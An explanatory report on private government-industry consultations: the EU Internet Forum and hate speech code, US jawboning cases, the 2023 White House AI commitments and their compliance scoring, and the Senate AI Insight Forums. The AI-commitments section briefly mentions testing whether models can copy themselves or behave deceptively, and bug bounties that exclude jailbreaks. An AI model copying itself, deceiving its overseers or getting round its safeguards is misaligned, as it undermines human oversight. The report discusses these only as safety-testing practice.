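The rise to 2019 was large, and the platforms clearly became quicker to act on these groups' reports, but the code may not have been the only cause. Germany passed a law in 2017 that allowed fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that failed to deal with illegal posts, and the companies were also improving their automatic detection. Performance then slipped. By 2022 only TikTok was reviewing reports faster than the year before, and Twitter removed 45.4% of reported posts. The companies were still meeting their commitment, which was only to review a majority of reports within a day.

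A removal rate does not measure how much hate speech is on a platform or how much of it the company finds. The 2022 sample was 3,634 reports from 36 organisations, and it reflected their interests and languages. A higher rate is also not always better. No court had ruled on the posts, and Facebook disagreed with the groups about 15.5% of them. The yearly tests did not measure wrongful removal, so a company that deleted every reported post would have scored 100%. The Commission's 2019 assessment gives some idea of Facebook's errors. In three months, the company received 1.1 million appeals over hate speech decisions and restored 130,000 items.

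The companies also knew roughly when each test would take place. One participant told Michalon that during testing "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" in the relevant departments. The groups Michalon surveyed rated how well the results represented normal conduct at about 2.7 out of 5, in both 2019 and 2022. INACH's *Results of the Monitoring Exercise of online hate speech* (2019) offers a partial check on the effect of advance notice. INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, and its partners reported 432 posts without warning the platforms. The platforms removed 70.6%, almost the same as in the last official round, but YouTube's rate fell from 85.4% to 67.8%. Advance notice may have raised YouTube's rate considerably without changing the average much, though the sample was small.

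The Commission announced in March 2017 that companies had removed 90% of the material Europol referred to them as terrorist content. Cornelia Ernst, a German member of the European Parliament, asked in *EU Internet Forum and content removal* (Ernst, 2017) what proportion of that material was illegal. The 90% figure doesn't answer her question, because Europol's referrals asked companies to check content against their own terms of service, so it measures only how often the companies agreed with Europol.

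### From pledges to binding law

EU governments kept open the option of legislating throughout. In June 2017 their leaders called on the industry to build better tools for automatic detection and removal, and said that EU laws would follow "if necessary", according to the European Commission's *EU Internet Forum* (2017). The Commission proposed a law in September 2018, arguing that voluntary cooperation had been too slow and had missed many smaller platforms. The Forum continued its work, and in October 2019 it adopted a protocol for responding quickly when terrorist content spreads virally (Rucz, 2020, *EU Internet Forum adopts “Crisis Protocol” to prevent viral spread*).

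Regulation 2021/784, which has applied since June 2022, lets a national authority order a platform to remove terrorist content within one hour. It covers platforms of any size that offer services in the EU and do business there, including those that never came to the Forum. A company that systematically fails to comply can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The law protects material published for journalism, education, research or art. Platforms must publish yearly reports and handle users' complaints, and both the company and the user can challenge an order in court. The original proposal would also have made platforms set up procedures for answering police referrals, but the final text left that out.

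The regulation therefore has three things the Forum's promises lacked: an authority that can question the company, a penalty for failure and a way for users to contest the result. It took almost three years to pass and began to apply a year later, whereas the hate speech code took about six months. Europol can still use the informal route of sending voluntary referrals.

The Commission tied the hate speech code to law more loosely. In January 2025 it endorsed a revised version under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, and the largest signatories now face yearly independent audits of their compliance with the code. The Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) reported that the platforms tested were still reviewing most reports within 24 hours. INACH (2026), which coordinated the same round of tests, found that YouTube responded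 to only 20% of reports within that time and showed no sign of having assessed 74%. A platform can review a post without replying, which may explain part of the gap. Most of the companies also said many of the reports were mistaken or open to dispute. The Commission warns against comparing these results with earlier rounds because the method changed.

### The San Jose meeting

The American meetings began with less structure. On January 8, 2016, five weeks after the Forum's launch, President Obama's attorney general, the directors of the FBI and national intelligence, the head of the NSA and other senior security officials flew to San Jose, California. They met privately with Tim Cook of Apple, Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook and executives from Google, Twitter, Microsoft and other companies to discuss how Islamic State used the internet.

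The White House published a short agenda, which Techdirt reprinted in *The White House Asks Silicon Valley What To Do To 'Disrupt' ISIS* (2016). A fuller briefing leaked the same day to The Intercept, which reported it in *White House Raises Encryption Threat in Silicon Valley Summit* (2016). In the briefing, officials asked whether there were "high-level principles we could agree on", including on encrypted messages that police could not read even with a court order. They also asked companies to help promote messages against Islamic State. NPR (2016) noted that Cisco, a large maker of network equipment with an interest in encryption, was not invited to the meeting.

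People familiar with the discussion told The Guardian, for *Silicon Valley appears open to helping US spy agencies after terrorism summit*, that Sandberg explained how Facebook let users flag posts by people who seemed suicidal, and that officials wondered whether a similar system could identify people who were becoming radicalised. They also said Cook told officials that the government should publicly support strong encryption. In the briefing, officials had also asked whether a system for flagging terrorist content would be more viable if it were "clearly independent from government involvement".

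The meeting produced no announced agreement, but the contacts continued. Reuters, in a report carried by Fortune (2016), described a second meeting the next month and said that several social media companies had responded to pressure from the White House and lawmakers. In April 2020, three years after Obama left office, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2020), a privacy group, announced that it had obtained the attendance list, agenda and planning emails for a 2016 meeting under FOIA.

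### The election-security meetings

Russia used fake social media accounts to interfere in the 2016 US presidential election, and social media companies were slow to notice. The FBI set up a Foreign Influence Task Force in 2017, and the next year Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose duties include protecting election systems. Both agencies began to meet regularly with Facebook, Google, Twitter, Microsoft and other platforms. The meetings became more frequent as elections approached and were weekly by the end of the 2020 campaign. The companies acknowledged the meetings in a joint statement in August 2020, but neither side published minutes.

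Much of the discussion was briefing, with officials describing foreign operations and companies describing the suspicious networks they had found. The FBI also sent companies lists of accounts that it linked to foreign governments, and during the 2020 election it flagged posts with false information about when or how to vote. CISA forwarded complaints from state and local election officials, a practice it called switchboarding and had stopped by the 2022 elections. The companies decided for themselves which accounts and posts to remove.

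Before the 2020 election, FBI officials repeatedly warned platforms to expect a "hack-and-leak" operation, in which foreign agents would publish stolen documents. In October, the *New York Post* ran a story based on files from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son. Twitter temporarily blocked links to the story, and Facebook limited its spread. The FBI had held the laptop since December 2019 and knew it was real. Nobody has shown that agents asked the companies to remove the story, but their general warning made the companies more likely to suspect it, and the bureau did not correct them.

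### Jawboning, and the rule in NRA v. Vullo

Lawyers call this kind of contact jawboning when officials informally pressure a private company to do something no law requires. In the US, an official who ordered a platform to delete a lawful opinion would usually violate the First Amendment, but an official can still ask. The company may agree because the request makes sense, or because the same government can bring an antitrust case against it or weaken the law that protects platforms from lawsuits over their users' posts. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a user whose post is removed has a constitutional claim only if officials were responsible for the company's decision.

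The leading precedent, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, dates from 1963. A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited the distributors. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court held that its system of informal censorship was unconstitutional.

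In *NRA v. Vullo*, decided unanimously on May 30, 2024, the Court applied that reasoning to a private meeting. Maria Vullo was New York's chief financial regulator in 2018, when a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. According to the National Rifle Association, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's soon afterwards and raised breaches of insurance law in their business. She allegedly told them she would be less interested in pursuing the breaches if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held that this would be unlawful coercion if true.

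An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten to use the state's power to punish or suppress its views. Judges ask whether the listener could reasonably have understood the official to be threatening adverse government action. They look at the official's authority over the listener, the words and tone, any mention of consequences, and how the listener reacted. No single factor decides the case. Vullo had direct power over Lloyd's, which made a polite remark from her more threatening than the same remark from a member of a city council.

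The test depends on details that outsiders usually can't learn about a closed-door meeting. A readout with the words "discussed compliance" would fit either version of Vullo's meeting. The case produced a rule, but in 2025 an appeals court granted Vullo immunity from damages because it found that the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

### Murthy v. Missouri

Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued the Biden administration in May 2022, saying officials had pushed platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19, the Hunter Biden story and the 2020 election. The individuals included two academic critics of lockdowns, a psychiatrist, an anti-mandate activist and the owner of a right-wing news site. The case covered the FBI and CISA meetings, as well as public threats and private emails from the White House. Judge Terry Doughty of the federal district court in western Louisiana let the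 plaintiffs collect internal messages and question officials under oath before a trial.

On July 4, 2023, Judge Doughty found that the plaintiffs were likely to win. He described White House staff angrily demanding that platforms remove posts while the administration talked of changing the platforms' legal protection. His findings on the election meetings relied on the testimony of Elvis Chan, an FBI agent who estimated that platforms took down about half of the posts the bureau flagged. The order barred many officials from meeting companies to urge the removal of protected speech, with exceptions for crime, national security and foreign interference. The appeals court narrowed the order and limited it to fewer agencies, but agreed that officials had probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court suspended the order in October 2023 while it considered the case.

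On June 26, 2024, the Court ruled 6–3 that none of the plaintiffs had standing, the personal stake required to sue. They wanted an order about future conduct, so they had to show that a particular platform was likely to restrict their posts soon because of a particular official. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often acted before officials contacted them. The pressure had also eased by the time of the lawsuit. The Court did not decide whether officials had coerced anyone.

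Barrett said that many of Doughty's findings appeared to be clearly wrong. For example, Doughty had written that Twitter gave the White House a "streamlined process for censorship requests," but the underlying emails concerned a fake account in the name of Biden's granddaughter and a portal for reporting similar cases. Justice Samuel Alito dissented. He thought that at least one plaintiff had proved enough, and that the White House's campaign was subtler than Vullo's alleged threat but no less coercive.

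Contact dropped sharply after Doughty's order, and the FBI resumed it in 2024 under new procedures. The FBI and the Justice Department had held the meetings for more than five years. In July 2024, the department's inspector general reported that neither had a specific policy on sharing such information with social media companies until 2024.

### The 2026 consent decree

The lawsuit continued after the ruling, and Doughty allowed the plaintiffs to look for better evidence of standing. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and signed an order that accepted much of their account. One plaintiff, Jay Bhattacharya, left the case to run the National Institutes of Health, which was a defendant. Particle News reports that the two sides signed a settlement in March 2026 and that Doughty approved it.

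The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* forbids the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA to threaten platforms with punishment in order to get protected speech removed. They also may not direct or veto moderation decisions. They may still give companies information and say publicly that a post is wrong. The terms last ten years and are narrow:

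- They cover five platforms, Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube, and only posts by the plaintiffs, including the two states' officials and agencies acting in an official capacity.
- The injunction does not name the FBI or the White House.
- An agency has at least 15 business days to fix a violation before the plaintiffs can go to court.
- The judge can only order the agency to withdraw a statement and declare it void. There is no fine.

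The decree settling *Missouri v. Biden* states that it is not an admission of any fact or law, although *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt, 2026) presented the settlement as establishing that the government had censored Americans. The decree does not apply to AI companies, but the constitutional rule in *Vullo* does.

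### Steering and coercion

The EU Forum gave some grounds for fearing regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. The companies helped write the code, their own terms of service became its first standard, and the Commission kept papers from the public to protect the companies' goodwill. The Forum also gave grounds for the opposite fear, that governments coerce companies, because governments asked for voluntary action while preparing a law. EDRi made both complaints, and they are compatible. Officials got faster removals without having to pass a law or defend it in court, companies delayed binding rules and kept control of the details, and users were the ones harmed by any mistakes.

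The companies' own accounts leave it unclear whether they or the government decided what to remove. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, told a House committee in a letter that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" the company over Covid-19 posts, and that he regretted not objecting more openly. He also wrote that the company had made its own decisions to remove content. Both statements can be true, and the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost because they could not separate the effect of government pressure from the companies' own judgment.

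A company such as Lloyd's or a social media platform knows what an official said to it and can sue, but it may prefer to stay on good terms with its regulator. An affected user has more reason to sue but must first find out what was said. To show that pressure changed the company's decision, the user would need evidence of the official's request, any threat that came with it, and what the company had already planned to do. The *Murthy* plaintiffs had thousands of pages of emails and sworn testimony, far more than FOIA usually provides, and still could not connect most of the restrictions on their posts to a particular official.

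## The White House meeting and company pledges of 2023

In 2023 the Biden administration negotiated with AI companies in private and then announced a list of voluntary commitments, much as the European Commission had done with social media companies in 2016. The Commission tested every year whether the companies were keeping their commitments, but the White House arranged no such test. Outside researchers later had to work out from the AI companies' own publications what each had done.

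### The meeting of May 4

On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Nine other officials took part, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, national security adviser Jake Sullivan, White House chief of staff Jeff Zients and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy. President Biden dropped by. The White House (2023) named all of them in a readout the same day. The list included nobody from Congress, universities, civil-society groups, Meta or Amazon.

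The White House disclosed much less about what was said. Its readout listed three topics of "frank and constructive discussion": how open companies should be about their systems, how to evaluate their safety, and how to protect them from attackers. Officials and executives agreed that more work was needed, and the executives promised to keep talking to the administration. The readout attributed no view to any executive and did not mention a written pledge. Harris hinted at one when she said in a separate statement that she looked forward to "the follow through and follow up in the weeks to come", as quoted in GovCon Wire's *Vice President Kamala Harris, Tech Industry CEOs Meet to Discuss AI Safety*.

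The Federal Advisory Committee Act probably did not apply, since the officials wanted promises from the companies rather than joint advice. The Freedom of Information Act covered any notes that Raimondo and Prabhakar took back to their offices, but not notes taken by most of the other officials.

### Eleven weeks of drafting

Little is public about how the commitments were written. Most of what is known comes from the accompanying White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). After the May meeting, the White House hosted another meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. In June, Biden met AI experts and researchers in San Francisco. In early July, Harris met consumer protection, labor and civil rights leaders, separately from the companies. The administration also consulted 20 foreign governments, including Brazil, Japan,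 Kenya and the UK.

The White House said it had consulted the governments "on the voluntary commitments", but it described Harris's conversation with the civil-society leaders as being about "risks related to AI". Those leaders may have seen a draft, but the White House did not say so. It also did not say who wrote the first version, what changes the companies asked for or what officials conceded.

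On July 21 Biden hosted Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to announce the result. Raimondo and Zients hosted a second event on September 12, where Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. Elon Musk's xAI never publicly joined, and FedScoop could not establish whether the White House had asked it to (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*).

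The July and September signatories agreed to slightly different texts. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the July version covered only models more powerful overall than any then released, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without having to test it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Most of the September companies were not at the frontier, so the July wording would have required almost nothing of them.

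### Objections, and the defence of speed

Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to both the process and the result. In a comment reprinted in the institute's *Top tech firms commit to AI safeguards*, Kak called it inadequate for a "closed-door deliberation with corporate actors" to end in voluntary promises. Kak argued that the people in the room had determined the list of pledges, which covered problems that companies could address without changing their business and left out competition. On privacy and bias, the companies promised research, although plenty already existed. Kak argued that a wider public debate would have raised demands that companies would almost certainly not accept voluntarily.

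Other groups were more welcoming but wanted legislation. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the privacy group EPIC told Common Dreams that the group appreciated the administration's efforts but that Congress and regulators had to set enforceable rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said it looked forward to working with the administration and Congress to put safeguards in place.

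Officials defended the commitments as something they could get immediately. The White House said in September that it was working with companies "to take steps now" while it moved on regulation. Saenz reported in *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies* that a senior official told CNN about the second round in similar terms. Several people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first round, agreed that pledges were a good first step because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let lawmakers watch a policy in use before writing it into a bill.

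Eleven weeks is very fast compared with the almost three years it took to pass the EU's law on terrorist content. Speed is a good reason not to wait for Congress, but it doesn't explain why civil-society groups could not comment on a draft that officials had time to discuss with 20 governments.

### What the companies promised

Outsiders can check some of the eight commitments much more fully than others. The last column of the table shows the average score Wang and colleagues gave the 16 companies for what they had publicly shown by the end of 2024.

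| Commitment | Can an outsider check it? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release, partly with independent experts | Partly. Companies can publish results, but only they know how thorough the tests were | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | Hardly. The exchanges are mostly private | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights against theft and leaks | Hardly. The safeguards are internal, and some need to stay secret | 23% |
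| Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | Yes. The terms of a reward scheme are public | 34% |
| Help users recognise AI-made audio and images | Yes. Anyone can test a file for a watermark | 92% |
| Publish each system's capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Yes, although a report may omit things | 64% |
| Prioritise research on bias, privacy and other societal risks | Partly. Papers are public, but budgets and priorities are not | 55% |
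| Use AI on major problems such as cancer and climate change | Hardly. Almost any project would count | 35% |

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI system, and someone who steals them can run the system without the developer's safeguards. The testing commitment was the most detailed. Companies pledged to do red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, in five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the use of tools and physical systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal harms such as discrimination.

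The commitments on testing, sharing warnings and guarding model weights are the most relevant to a catastrophe, and they are among the hardest for outsiders to check. A government can check them if it has testing staff and access to the models, but the text did not require companies to provide that access.

### How the scoring worked

Wang and colleagues, researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, split the commitments into 30 indicators, using the White House's own wording. For example, they split the commitment on societal risks into four questions about whether the company empowered its trust and safety teams, advanced safety research, advanced privacy and protected children. A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed it had taken that step, and zero otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses.

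The White House had not defined success, so the researchers wrote their own definitions. For example, a company earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams only if it identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

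The average company scored 53.3%.

| Signed | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Apple had only about five months between signing and the cut-off date, while the first two groups each had more than 15. The researchers suspected that the July companies scored better because the commitments already matched how they worked. If so, the scores measure how well the commitments described the leading companies' existing practices, and are weak evidence of whether signing changed them.

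Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and ten companies met none. The paper also gives a lower average, 17%, with eleven companies at zero. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed score tables but is counted as zero in the lower average.

The high score for watermarking is misleading because half of the 16 companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The other eight still averaged 84%, the best result for any commitment, though Apple scored zero.

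Individual indicators are more informative than the averages:

- Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the listed risks.
- The same two were the only ones credited with sharing non-public information with the government. Both had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing centre and the forerunner of CAISI, examine their models.
- All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them.
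- No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

### What the scores leave out

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required publication, and a firm with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. Some signatories, such as those that mostly do not develop models, had few weights to protect. The researchers accepted these points but noted that at least one company had met each security indicator, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

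The scoring was also generous in places. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even when the company also did something that counteracted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although its encrypted messaging makes abuse harder to detect. A high score therefore means that a company published evidence of some relevant activity, not that the activity was sufficient.

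Wang and colleagues recommended more precise commitments, written for each company or type of company, with, for instance, a public progress report due after six months. Such a report would have addressed much of the criticism without delaying the July announcement.

### The companies' own accounts

In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked signatories to describe their progress on each commitment. The replies (Brennan Center, 2025) show how much the wording left open to interpretation. Under information sharing, Google listed a shared safety benchmark, tools for a US research programme and its signature on the Seoul safety commitments of 2024, so it counted a new promise as progress on an old one. It gave no example of telling a government about a dangerous capability. Under model weights, it described its general security framework and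 a new industry coalition, but no programme against insider threats.

Amazon replied in general terms. It described how it encrypted customers' data, which is different from protecting its own model weights. It was more specific about the watermarks it said it built into the output of its image and video models, and about working with other companies to test whether models would help with weapons or behave deceptively.

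Journalists and independent researchers had reached similar conclusions earlier. *MIT Technology Review* questioned the seven original signatories in 2024, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the magazine found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on information sharing and public reporting. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told *Transformer* that most companies technically met most commitments, often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting some flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether models could copy themselves, though the commitments named that risk. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber skills, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

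Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's reward scheme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of that year, gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment. OpenAI may have changed the scheme in between, or the two assessments may have applied different standards, which the commitment's wording would allow.

A company can test its models and still test them badly. *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024, into one week. "We basically failed at the process," an OpenAI whistleblower told the paper. Grant Fergusson of EPIC complained to Transformer that outsiders did not know what the companies had tested for or what they had found.

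Pressure from competitors could weaken the promises further. Amy Miller (2024) reported that former employees and board members of AI companies were warning lawmakers that huge investments and rising valuations could undermine the promises. David Evan Harris (2024), a former Facebook employee, told a Senate committee that the White House commitments were "positive steps. But not enough". For example, he said, Facebook reduced the number of viral videos on its service in 2018 but later brought them back to compete with TikTok, which had supplied them instead. The analogy supports binding rules for the whole industry, including companies that never signed, although it concerns a product decision rather than a promise to a government.

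### The executive order, and what is left of the promises

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed an executive order that made some of the pledges legal requirements. Developers of the largest new models had to report their training plans, red-teaming results and protection of model weights to the Commerce Department. *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies' self-regulation*, from the University of California research institute CITRIS, described the order as expanding the scope of the commitments. The order could apply to companies that had not signed them. But the reports went to the government and gave the public no new way to check what companies were doing.

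President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. That ended the legal duty but not the companies' voluntary promises. Under their text, the promises would last until regulations on the same issues came into force. A company could now argue that California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on frontier models, has replaced some of them.

Few companies have said plainly that they still accept the commitments. After Trump's election in November 2024, FedScoop asked all 16 whether they did. Inflection and Scale AI said they would keep them, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce answered in general terms, and FedScoop printed no reply from the other seven. The three that gave a clear answer had all scored 50% or less in the compliance study, so reaffirming the commitments was not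 a reliable sign that a company had kept them.

Anthropic then removed the 2023 commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed the removal. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported on March 6 that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had said the company still intended to honor them. Wang and colleagues nevertheless praised Anthropic for keeping a public page that matches its practices to its various pledges. The July 23, 2026 version of the page describes a separate framework for complying with SB 53 that covers dangerous capabilities and the protection of model weights. The page's notes on related commitments cite the Seoul commitments, a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies, and a 2024 White House pledge on sexual images, but not the July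 2023 pledges.

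## The Senate's private AI forums of 2023

While the White House was collecting pledges from AI companies in 2023, the Senate's leaders were trying to prepare a law. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, hosted nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Schumer had said in June that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a technology changing so fast. The forums were consultations, and Gabby Miller's running log for the news site Tech Policy Press, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023), records that nobody proposed or made a voluntary commitment at the first one.

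### The first forum

The hosts' official list for September 13 has 31 names, including the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, IBM, Palantir and Tesla, along with Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Three union leaders came, from the AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers and the Writers Guild. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights group, also sent representatives. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, who studies algorithmic bias, was the only academic. Miller counted 22 guests, and the other names on the list are probably mostly deputies. Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) reported that Schumer had asked executives leaving after the morning session to send a senior colleague for the afternoon.

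The hosts kept out the press and the public. More than 65 senators attended, but only the hosts could question the guests aloud. The other senators could submit written questions, according to NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*. Schumer had described the plan as experts talking to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door*. Each guest spoke for up to three minutes on any topic, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion.

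Outsiders learned about the discussion mainly from what people chose to tell reporters. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reconstructed part of it in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others about whether to*. Mark Zuckerberg raised the question of open and closed models, IBM's Arvind Krishna opposed the licences that other companies favoured, and Elon Musk and Schmidt warned of existential risk. During a break, Musk told reporters that it was important to have "a referee". Sundar Pichai of Google declined to give details.

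Accounts differ even on the forums' best-known moment. Schumer told reporters that he had asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and that "every single person raised their hands". At the second forum, he recalled asking about regulating AI. According to the hosts' summary, published in May 2024, everyone agreed that government should foster AI innovation "while establishing appropriate guardrails". An executive could accept that last version without wanting much regulation. There is no public transcript to show what the participants agreed to.

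### A public hearing the day before

On September 12, Microsoft president Brad Smith publicly told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should "require safety brakes for AI that controls or manages critical infrastructure", according to Fox Business' *Josh Hawley says tech CEOs will 'absolutely' use AI to censor conservatives*. He joined the private forum the next day, but no official record shows whether he repeated the point there.

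Witnesses before that subcommittee usually testify under oath, so a deliberate lie can be perjury. Senators of both parties question them and can send written questions afterwards, and the answers go into the published record. A transcript lets anyone compare a company's testimony with its later conduct. Sam Altman told the same subcommittee in May 2023 that regulation was "essential", and critics can still hold that statement against OpenAI. The forum had no such public record. Most of the senators present could not ask follow-up questions, although they were the officials best placed to hold the companies to account.

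Public hearings have weaknesses too. Senators often have only a few minutes each and may use them to make speeches, and companies can dominate the witness list. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) investigated industry influence in six of the subcommittee's hearings from 2023 and 2024 by sorting the testimony into recurring themes. Such a study is possible because the testimony is public, while the only comparable material from the forums is a set of prepared statements.

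### The objections and Schumer's defence

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who attended, told NBC News that technology billionaires wanted "to lobby Congress behind closed doors with no questions asked". Josh Hawley, a Republican, stayed away and called the forum "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age". He did support AI legislation, and he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had just proposed licences for high-risk systems and a new oversight body. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute estimated the attendees' combined net worth at $550 billion and doubted that such a group could represent the public.

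Schumer replied that senators needed to hear from experts in a highly technical field. He compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American chipmaking (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*). His reply explained why he invited the executives but not why he excluded reporters. The hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, came closer to explaining this in 2024, when they wrote that they had wanted an "unvarnished discussion" in which experts could challenge each other candidly.

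Some evidence suggests that the format worked. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, said she had expected "a nothingburger" but had learned a lot. Miller found that participants at the fourth forum could speak more freely than at a hearing. Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, described how the software helped to identify Russian soldiers and find child predators. A labour leader answered that employers and others had used facial recognition to watch workers and identify protesters. Witnesses at a hearing rarely get to argue with each other like this. They could do so here because the hosts let guests respond to one another, which the hosts could also have done with reporters in the room.

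At the eighth forum, on catastrophic risk, Schumer asked each of the 17 participants to give their "p(doom)", their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, in 30 seconds or less. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that several people said zero, and that they were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest in AI. OpenAI's head of preparedness and an Anthropic co-founder attended, but the hosts did not publish anyone's answer. Their summary says only that participants "varied substantially in their level of concern". Company staff might have been more guarded in public, but Altman and other AI executives had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction that May, so the subject itself did not require privacy.

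### Who attended all nine

The official lists contain 174 names but only 169 different people, because five attended twice. The table sorts them by the affiliation given on the lists. "Business" covers companies, investors, consultancies, law firms and trade associations. "Non-profits" covers civil rights and advocacy groups, think tanks, research non-profits and professional associations.

| Forum | Names | Business | Non-profits | Academia | Unions | Others |
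|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inaugural | 31 | 19 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2. Innovation | 21 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Workforce | 15 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4. High-impact uses | 16 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Elections | 18 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 6. Privacy and liability | 16 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Transparency and copyright | 19 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 8. AI risks | 17 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
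| 9. National security | 21 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **All** | **174** | **76** | **53** | **22** | **16** | **7** |

Business accounted for 44% of the names, the largest share. A few people could be classified differently, such as Schmidt, who is listed as the chair of a think tank. Miller's own count after six forums was similar, with 44 of 108 attendees from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia.

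The average doesn't account for how many senators attended each forum. Business supplied 61% of the names on the guest list for the first forum, which about two-thirds of the Senate attended. Miller lists only two senators, besides the hosts, who came to any part of the eighth forum and five who came to the ninth. Most senators therefore probably saw only the first forum, where companies had their largest share of the seats, and missed the later, better balanced ones.

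An invitation also did not guarantee much time to speak. At the fourth forum, 16 people shared two hours, and Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, said there was no chance to speak again about biased algorithms in banking.

### Why no records law could open the room

The Federal Advisory Committee Act and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) do not apply to Congress, and the Senate's rules on open hearings did not apply because the four senators who hosted the forums were not a committee. A FOIA request to a federal agency could obtain only forum papers that someone had sent to that agency.

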